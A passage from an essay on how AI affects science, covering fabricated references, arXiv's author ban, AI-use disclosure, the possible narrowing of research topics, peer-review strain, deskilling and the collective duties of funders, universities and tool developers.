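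Three people who did not know the program's verdicts checked 500 entries and put its precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may not be fabrications. The team did not measure how many fabrications the program missed, and it excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, so any invented references among them were not counted. Topaz therefore considers the figures conservative, and he is probably right.

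The audit is much weaker evidence about misconduct, because it can't show what any author knew. Topaz and colleagues name three possible causes: uncritical use of AI, deliberate deception and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers. James Heathers, who investigates suspect research, found the same few odd errors, including a misspelling of the mathematician Kolmogorov's name, in about 200 papers on patient data. He suspects that a paper mill sold variants of one text. Someone who buys a paper knows they didn't do the research, but an author with one false reference among 60 may only have been careless. Three or more are harder to explain as a slip, though an author who never looked at the reference list could have 20 through negligence alone.

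Publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, about 45, and none because of the false references. Doctors may rely on some of these papers, since 79 were systematic reviews and 28 reported clinical trials. A journal can correct a reference without proving anyone's guilt, so the difficulty of showing fault doesn't excuse the delay. Some editors have published false references themselves. In an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal, at least nine of 31 references did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch.

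### arXiv's one-year ban

The preprint server arXiv penalizes unchecked AI output without investigating what the authors knew. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for everyone listed as an author on a paper that contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. According to Nature, such evidence includes invented references and leftover remarks by the model, such as an offer to revise the summary it has just written. A moderator flags the paper, the section chair must confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them.

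In a post that FlowingData (2026) reproduces, Dietterich reasons that each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however the authors produced it. If they clearly left AI output unchecked, he writes, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

This goes a little too far, since an invented reference proves only that nobody checked that reference. A student who had nothing to do with the analysis may have compiled the list. But arXiv's moderators do not review papers in depth, so they must rely on authors to be careful, and visible carelessness is a good enough reason to stop relying on them and reject the paper. The ban needs the further justification Dietterich gave Nature, that arXiv was publicising its sanctions to deter others.

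Many researchers objected that the ban would punish innocent coauthors. Vitomir Kovanovic of Adelaide University writes in ScienceAlert (2026) that it seems harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of people because one of them included a false reference. In Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026), the economist James Miller asks what happens if an author cannot verify a citation because it is in a language they do not know. The Decoder reports a worry that people could abuse the rule by listing someone as a coauthor without asking.

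Miller's example is weaker than it sounds. Even if he can't judge whether a Japanese paper supports a claim, he can check that it exists. Citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim would rarely be incontrovertible evidence of anything, so arXiv is unlikely to ban him for it.

In July, Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, answered some of the other objections in CERN Courier (2026). Coauthors share responsibility only if they consented to the paper. If someone adds a name without permission, arXiv would generally report that person to their institution. If a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would not suspend every member. It would let the collaboration identify and punish whoever posted the paper, though it might also suspend that person.

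These exceptions do not help a member of a five-person team who agreed to the paper and trusted a colleague. The principal investigator is in that position when the pharmacologist lies to her. She could appeal, but if arXiv refused, it would be punishing her for an honest error. The threat of punishment still gives every author a reason to make sure that somebody checks the references, which is the best argument for joint responsibility. If arXiv exempted authors who can show that they had arranged a check, the penalty would be fairer and have nearly the same effect.

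Others think the penalty is too heavy even for the guilty. Luca Ambrogioni of the Donders Institute called it absurd to impose a permanent condition for one sloppy mistake, such as leaving a prompt in an appendix. Sigurðsson describes a milder policy than the announcement did. He says arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the condition after three such papers.

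Kovanovic would prefer that AI check whether every reference exists and that a person review the doubtful ones. This would prevent mistakes that a ban can only punish. Such checks are still compatible with a penalty, because authors can run them before they submit, and the easier the checks become, the less excuse authors have for skipping them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly arXiv has applied the rule. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in Nature, says arXiv banned a group of authors in May over invented references, but doesn't say how many. Sigurðsson says an algorithm looks for suspect papers and readers can report those it misses. He mentions several cases in which someone posted a collaboration's paper without clearance or named a collaboration that knew nothing about it. Without figures, outsiders also can't judge whether arXiv treats famous and unknown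 authors alike. Integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

The number of papers makes enforcement harder. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October. About 300 volunteers moderate the submissions. Dietterich says that arXiv is testing language models to help with screening but is far from using them. Someone can submit many thin papers whose references are all genuine, so the rise doesn't show that the ban has failed.

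### Disclosing AI use or defending every claim

Most journals also require authors to disclose their use of AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) compares this to declaring funding and conflicts of interest. Requirements differ between journals, and the International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes an attempt to agree on one standard, starting with journal articles. The European Commission wants researchers to disclose only substantial use, such as reviewing the literature, interpreting data or developing hypotheses, but not basic editing.

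Authors often seem to ignore these rules. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) states that disclosure is still the exception, although good figures are scarce. One analysis of more than a million papers and preprints found signs of language models in up to 22% of computer science papers, and Guillaume Cabanac of the University of Toulouse has collected 1,054 suspected cases of undeclared use. Neither number is a disclosure rate, which would require knowing how many authors in the same set of papers had used AI and how many of those had said so.

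The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren’t Disclosing AI Use* (2026) attributes authors' silence to unclear instructions and stigma, since researchers tend to trust their own use of AI but not other people's. Their fear of stigma is reasonable, because the Commission's guidelines cite research in which readers could give a text a lower score once they knew that AI had helped to write it. Junior researchers have the least influence and the most to lose from such a reaction, so a disclosure rule may work worst for them.

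Journals cannot easily catch researchers who don't disclose their AI use. Rock-Torcivia mentions a study in which AI detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the writing samples by non-native English speakers. Dorota Dobija, an editor who spoke at the Kozminski debate, therefore does not use a detector's score as grounds for rejecting a manuscript. She checks whether the sources exist and whether the argument is coherent.

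The alternative is to apply Morgan-Thomas's test from the same debate, which requires authors to defend each claim, whatever tool they used. *Beyond AI disclosure* (Tursunbayeva, 2026) adds that a named person should answer for each claim. Authors, reviewers, editors and publishers would each assess themselves against this standard and a duty to keep unpublished material confidential. Morgan-Thomas worries that disclosure without such accountability could become a mere performance. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* similarly objects to equating a standardised disclosure with taking responsibility.

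The invented reference supports this view. A statement that an AI agent drafted the paper would be true, but it would not remove the invented study. A named author who had to defend the claim about infected tissue would have to look up the study, and she would find that it doesn't exist.

The case of the dropped control wells is an argument for disclosing AI use. The principal investigator could have sincerely defended her main result, with graphs and a plausible mechanism, because she did not know that any data were missing. A sentence disclosing that the agent had written the outlier rule would have given a reviewer reason to ask for the script. Accountability for claims works only if authors know where their evidence is weak, and authors who use AI may not know this.

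Journals should therefore ask authors to answer for every claim, but to disclose AI use only where it could have changed a result, roughly as the Commission suggests. Editors also need a way to enforce the first duty, because authors can falsely say they can defend every claim as easily as they can falsely deny using AI. Editors could pick three claims from each accepted paper and ask the responsible author to send the source or data behind each one within a week. An author who had checked the claims would need perhaps an hour to reply.

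## Shared responsibility for how AI changes a field

A scientist can check every reference, disclose her use of AI and defend each claim in her paper, and still add to a problem that no misconduct investigation would find. When thousands of scientists use similar tools, their choices may together harm the field even if each one is reasonable. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which at least some of the people involved should have acted differently, because here it is possible that nobody should have.

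### Twelve laboratories and six questions

Suppose twelve laboratories study resistant bacteria. Two work on each of six questions, so they can check each other's results. Each laboratory publishes two papers a year. Then a company releases an AI tool that works very well on two of the questions, because hospitals have published large datasets on them. The tool is useless for the other four, such as how resistance spreads through hospital drains, because there are hardly any data on them.

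Laboratories working on the same question sometimes beat one another to a result. Suppose that if n laboratories use the tool on one of the data-rich questions, each publishes 8 − n papers a year.

| Laboratories on each data-rich question | Papers per laboratory there | Laboratories left for the other four questions | Papers in the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 42 |
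| 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 34 |

A laboratory on one of the other questions still publishes two papers a year, so it gains by moving to a data-rich question until each of those has five laboratories. A sixth would publish only two papers and gain nothing by moving. At that point, ten laboratories publish more than they did before the tool arrived and two publish the same, but at least two questions have nobody working on them. The last laboratories to move also reduce the field's total output, because each gains one paper a year while its four competitors lose one each.

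The example assumes that laboratories choose questions by how many papers they expect to publish. Many scientists choose for better reasons, but those who choose by paper count may find it easier to win their next grant.

### What 41 million papers show

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this kind of pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. The final version, which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 1980 to 2025.

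The team trained a language model to recognise the use of AI from titles and abstracts, because there were too many papers for people to read. They gave it natural-science papers from AI journals and conferences as examples of AI research, and a random selection of other papers as counterexamples. Twelve experts then labelled a sample by hand. Against their labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that falls with both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

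Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, the team converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects, and then measured how widely a sample of papers was spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that more people were working on related problems without engaging with each other's results. Topics with plenty of data attracted more AI research, as in the twelve laboratories example.

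Hao and colleagues found that AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers. They write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range, which makes this difference sound like a change over time. Papers that share a method may resemble one another for that reason alone, and papers that used electron microscopes would probably also cover a smaller range than papers that did not. AI papers were less than 1% of the total over those 45 years, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole very much, although their share has grown quickly.

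The career figures are open to a similar doubt. Scientists with money, data and ambition are more likely to adopt a new method, and would probably publish more than others even without it. Adopters still had an advantage when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't remove differences in ambition. The team concedes it cannot fully establish cause and effect.

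### Illusions of understanding

If a field did narrow, its members might not notice. Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, explain why in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They start from the fact that people rely on what others know and easily mistake it for their own knowledge. In one experiment, people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for this. Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that scientists who trust AI tools may be prone to.

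A scientist has the illusion of explanatory depth when she believes she understands something more deeply than she does. Her model may predict a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and still have little to do with its causes. The COVID-19 model that relied on whether patients were lying down is an extreme case.

The illusion of exploratory breadth is a field-wide belief that scientists are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only the ones AI tools can test. In the example, 30 of the 34 papers published each year are about the two data-rich questions. A new student who read them all might think the field was thriving and never learn that anyone had wondered about the drains.

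The third illusion, of objectivity, is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint. Some social scientists have proposed replacing survey participants with language models. A model's answers reflect its training data and its developers' choices, so a researcher could mistake the most common views in the training text for those of the population.

These problems partly predate AI. Messeri and Crockett point out that when online studies became popular, social scientists relied more on what people said about themselves and less on observing their behavior. Most of the experiments they cite tested members of the public, not scientists at work, so their essay gives reasons for concern but doesn't show how common these illusions are in laboratories. They don't oppose using AI, and they think the risk may be low when a researcher has a model write code that she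 could have written herself. But expertise protects against the first illusion better than the second, because even experts who understand their tools perfectly may all choose the questions those tools suit.

### Evidence that science has not narrowed

Several studies from 2026 cast doubt on the idea that AI is already narrowing science. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, measuring how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers differs. In physics and mathematics, the average difference did not change after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. In computer science, papers had been growing more alike since 2015, and the trend slowed slightly after 2021.

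Much of the apparent sharp convergence among biomedical papers after 2022 came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions. When the team removed 105 common phrases of this kind, most of the decline in variety disappeared. Researchers who skipped this step could have mistakenly reported a collapse in the variety of medical research.

However, their measure could miss some kinds of loss. If a large field dropped its hundred rarest topics, two papers drawn at random would still differ about as much as before.

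Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, well above the earlier trend. This is weaker evidence against narrowing than it seems, since six of the twelve laboratories in the example also moved to a question new to them, and the field covered less ground as a result. However, the study also found that papers in the major fields had spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics, which is hard to reconcile with a general narrowing. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change, and the scientists whose writing showed the strongest signs of AI had already been more exploratory before they could use it.

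AlphaFold is the clearest case of a tool that broadened research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after its predictions became available, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Early-stage drug development has not shown a similar increase so far. AlphaFold supplied something like data where there had been none, whereas the tool in the example helped only where data already existed.

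Other findings support the worry. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that, across a range of disciplines, papers based on AI generally cover fewer topics than other papers. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the literature the agents had started from. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel, often because they combine literatures that rarely meet. Both could be true, since many papers can each make an unusual combination and still cover the same few topics.

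How AI changes a field may depend on how capable the tools are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more of it. In these models, only highly capable AI leads them towards more novel questions.

These studies suggest that research done with AI methods clusters, as do agents' ideas, but they do not show that AI has narrowed science as a whole. The danger of narrowing would therefore grow if scientists let agents choose their questions, which few were doing in the years these studies cover.

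### More papers for the same reviewers

The strain on peer review is easier to see. For *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had access to the complete submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, which outsiders rarely get to read. They analysed 6,957 manuscripts and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 onwards, using a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

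The journal received 42% more manuscripts between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. This is not a clean comparison of submissions before and after ChatGPT, because authors could already use it for a year of the earlier period. But the number of manuscripts with little or no AI writing fell, so the growth came from those with more.

Editors invited revision and resubmission of 11.9% of manuscripts with little or no AI writing, 13.1% of those with light AI use, and 3.2% of those that AI had mostly written. When the team compared manuscripts by the same authors, the link between AI use and editorial decisions was no longer statistically significant, so the lower rate doesn't show that AI made the papers worse. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more.

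Whatever the cause, the journal needed more editors to handle these papers. It went from six deputy editors to eleven, and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, nearly all of them volunteers. More than 30% of its reviews now show some use of AI. Reviews with more AI writing focus more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same manuscript. Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that these reviews changed any decisions, probably because the editors relied on their own judgement and on the other reviewers.

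Reviewers' time is a shared resource that authors use for free. An author who submits a weak paper has a small chance of a large reward, and strangers do the work of rejecting it. The reward depends on the author's employer. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions increased more at business schools that had responded most strongly to a 2005 ranking based on a list of journals than at comparable schools. Gartenberg and colleagues caution that the response to the ranking is a noisy measure of incentives, but the result fits their view that AI made an old problem worse.

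### Skills and the training of students

Many mathematicians fear that AI will take away the work through which people learn their subject. Gartenberg and colleagues have a similar worry about their own field. They describe research as a craft that people learn by struggling with it, and argue that scientists who delegate the struggle to AI may lose the ability to recognise a good question. They did not measure any loss of skill.

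The best evidence on whether using AI weakens people's skills comes from fields other than scientific research. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved many more practice problems, but when they later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Experienced people may lose skills too. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before its introduction. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain the drop.

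Such results make it plausible that a doctoral student who never writes an analysis will learn less about analysis, as Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers also suggests. The evidence on working researchers is thin and mixed. According to Hill and Stein, structural biologists have continued to determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold, so this skill does not seem to be disappearing.

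Hao and colleagues report that teams on AI papers had 1.99 junior members on average, compared with 2.89 on other papers, which may matter more for training. The difference may exist just because computational projects need fewer people. Even so, a laboratory that replaces a student with an AI agent can still hire people trained by other laboratories, but this stops working once most laboratories do the same.

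### What a field would lose without AI

Asking scientists to use less AI would be the wrong response. Patients benefit if a laboratory finds a drug two years sooner, and biologists who could never have afforded to determine a structure by experiment can now look up a prediction. Kusumegi and colleagues, cited by Gartenberg and colleagues, found that scientists who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who did not. Some of the extra preprints will be padding, but probably not all.

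Scientists who write in a second language may have the most to gain from AI. A Brazilian biologist who spends a week polishing an English manuscript has a week less for research than her British competitor. Zheng and colleagues found the clearest movement into new literature among scientists in poorer countries where English is not the main language, though Chinese authors probably account for most of it.

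At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the native language had more of their papers rejected without review than other teams did, and using AI did not improve their chances. Among papers that reached reviewers, heavier use of AI counted against other teams but not against these. These figures come from one journal, and they don't show how much time the authors saved or whether they would have submitted a paper at all without help. A ban on AI writing would still hurt these teams the most.

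### Duties that no laboratory can fulfil alone

If each use of AI is reasonable, it is hard to say who should prevent the combined harm. One argument assigns the duty to the group:

1. If people can together prevent a serious harm at a reasonable cost, they have a duty to prevent it.
2. The twelve laboratories could together keep all six questions alive at a reasonable cost.
3. None of them could do so alone.
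4. So they have a duty as a group that none of them has individually.

The third premise is stronger than it may look. Suppose one laboratory leaves a data-rich question and returns to studying the drains. That leaves four laboratories on the question, so a laboratory working on one of the neglected questions can gain a paper a year by taking the empty place. If one does, the field will cover no more questions than before, even though the first laboratory gave up a third of its papers.

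The second premise is also plausible. If the laboratories agreed that no more than three of them would work on each data-rich question, six would be left for the other four questions, and the field would publish 42 papers a year instead of 34. But each laboratory on a data-rich question would publish five papers a year and each of the others two, so the agreement would not last unless the laboratories took turns or shared the credit.

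Critics object that such a duty binds no one. A duty must belong to somebody who can act on it, and twelve laboratories have no common budget, vote or other way of making decisions together. If the field narrows, each laboratory can truthfully say that it could not have prevented this, and there is nobody else to blame.

The philosopher Virginia Held answered a similar objection in 1970 by arguing that even strangers who happen to be in the same place can be responsible for failing to organise themselves when they clearly need to. On this view, the group's duty gives each member a smaller one she *can* fulfil, which is to help create a way of deciding together and then do her share. A laboratory head could raise the neglected questions at the field's annual meeting, or support a rule that meant publishing one fewer paper a year if it also bound her competitors.

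This seems a good answer, though it requires little of anyone until the harm is reasonably clear. Reviewers are already overloaded, so scientists have a duty to organise about that now. The evidence on narrowing is more doubtful, so the duty there is mainly to keep measuring it. Scientists rarely have to start from nothing, because funders, universities and learned societies already have budgets and rules, and can be held to account for how they use them.

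### What institutions and tool developers could do

Funders have the most direct influence over which questions scientists study. If the funder in the example counted each paper on a neglected question as two, a laboratory working on one would have no reason to become the fourth on a data-rich question, and movement would stop at three. A real funder would first have to find out which questions people are abandoning, and could easily guess wrong. It may be safer to pay for data on subjects that have little, since a lack of data seems to keep AI research away. Money for speed alone could be wasted. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, criticises funders who treat AI as a "magic accelerant" when the delay lies elsewhere. Writing a paper faster helps little if it then has to wait for a reviewer.

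Universities decide what counts for promotion. If promotion committees read a candidate's three best papers and ignored the total number, researchers would have much less reason to submit weak papers. Universities could also require doctoral students to do and defend at least one full analysis without AI before they supervise an AI agent.

Learned societies can coordinate journals, which matters because a paper that one journal rejects can go to the next. Gartenberg and colleagues traced rejected manuscripts and found that 1.9% of those mostly written by AI later appeared in a journal, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI writing. The 1.9% represents only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal. A common limit on submissions, like the one arXiv introduced for its own server, would be harder to avoid than one journal's rule. Societies could also publish a yearly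 count of how many groups work on each major question, so that newcomers would at least know how crowded or neglected each one is.

Developers can change what their tools suggest. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page by James Evans, one of Hao's coauthors, and his team, calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise" that help people make new kinds of observation as well as analyse existing data. A developer can also see how often its system gives different laboratories the same idea, which no user can see. An agent that has proposed one hypothesis to 200 groups this year could tell the next group so without naming the others. That group might still go ahead, but it would know the question was crowded before committing a student to it.
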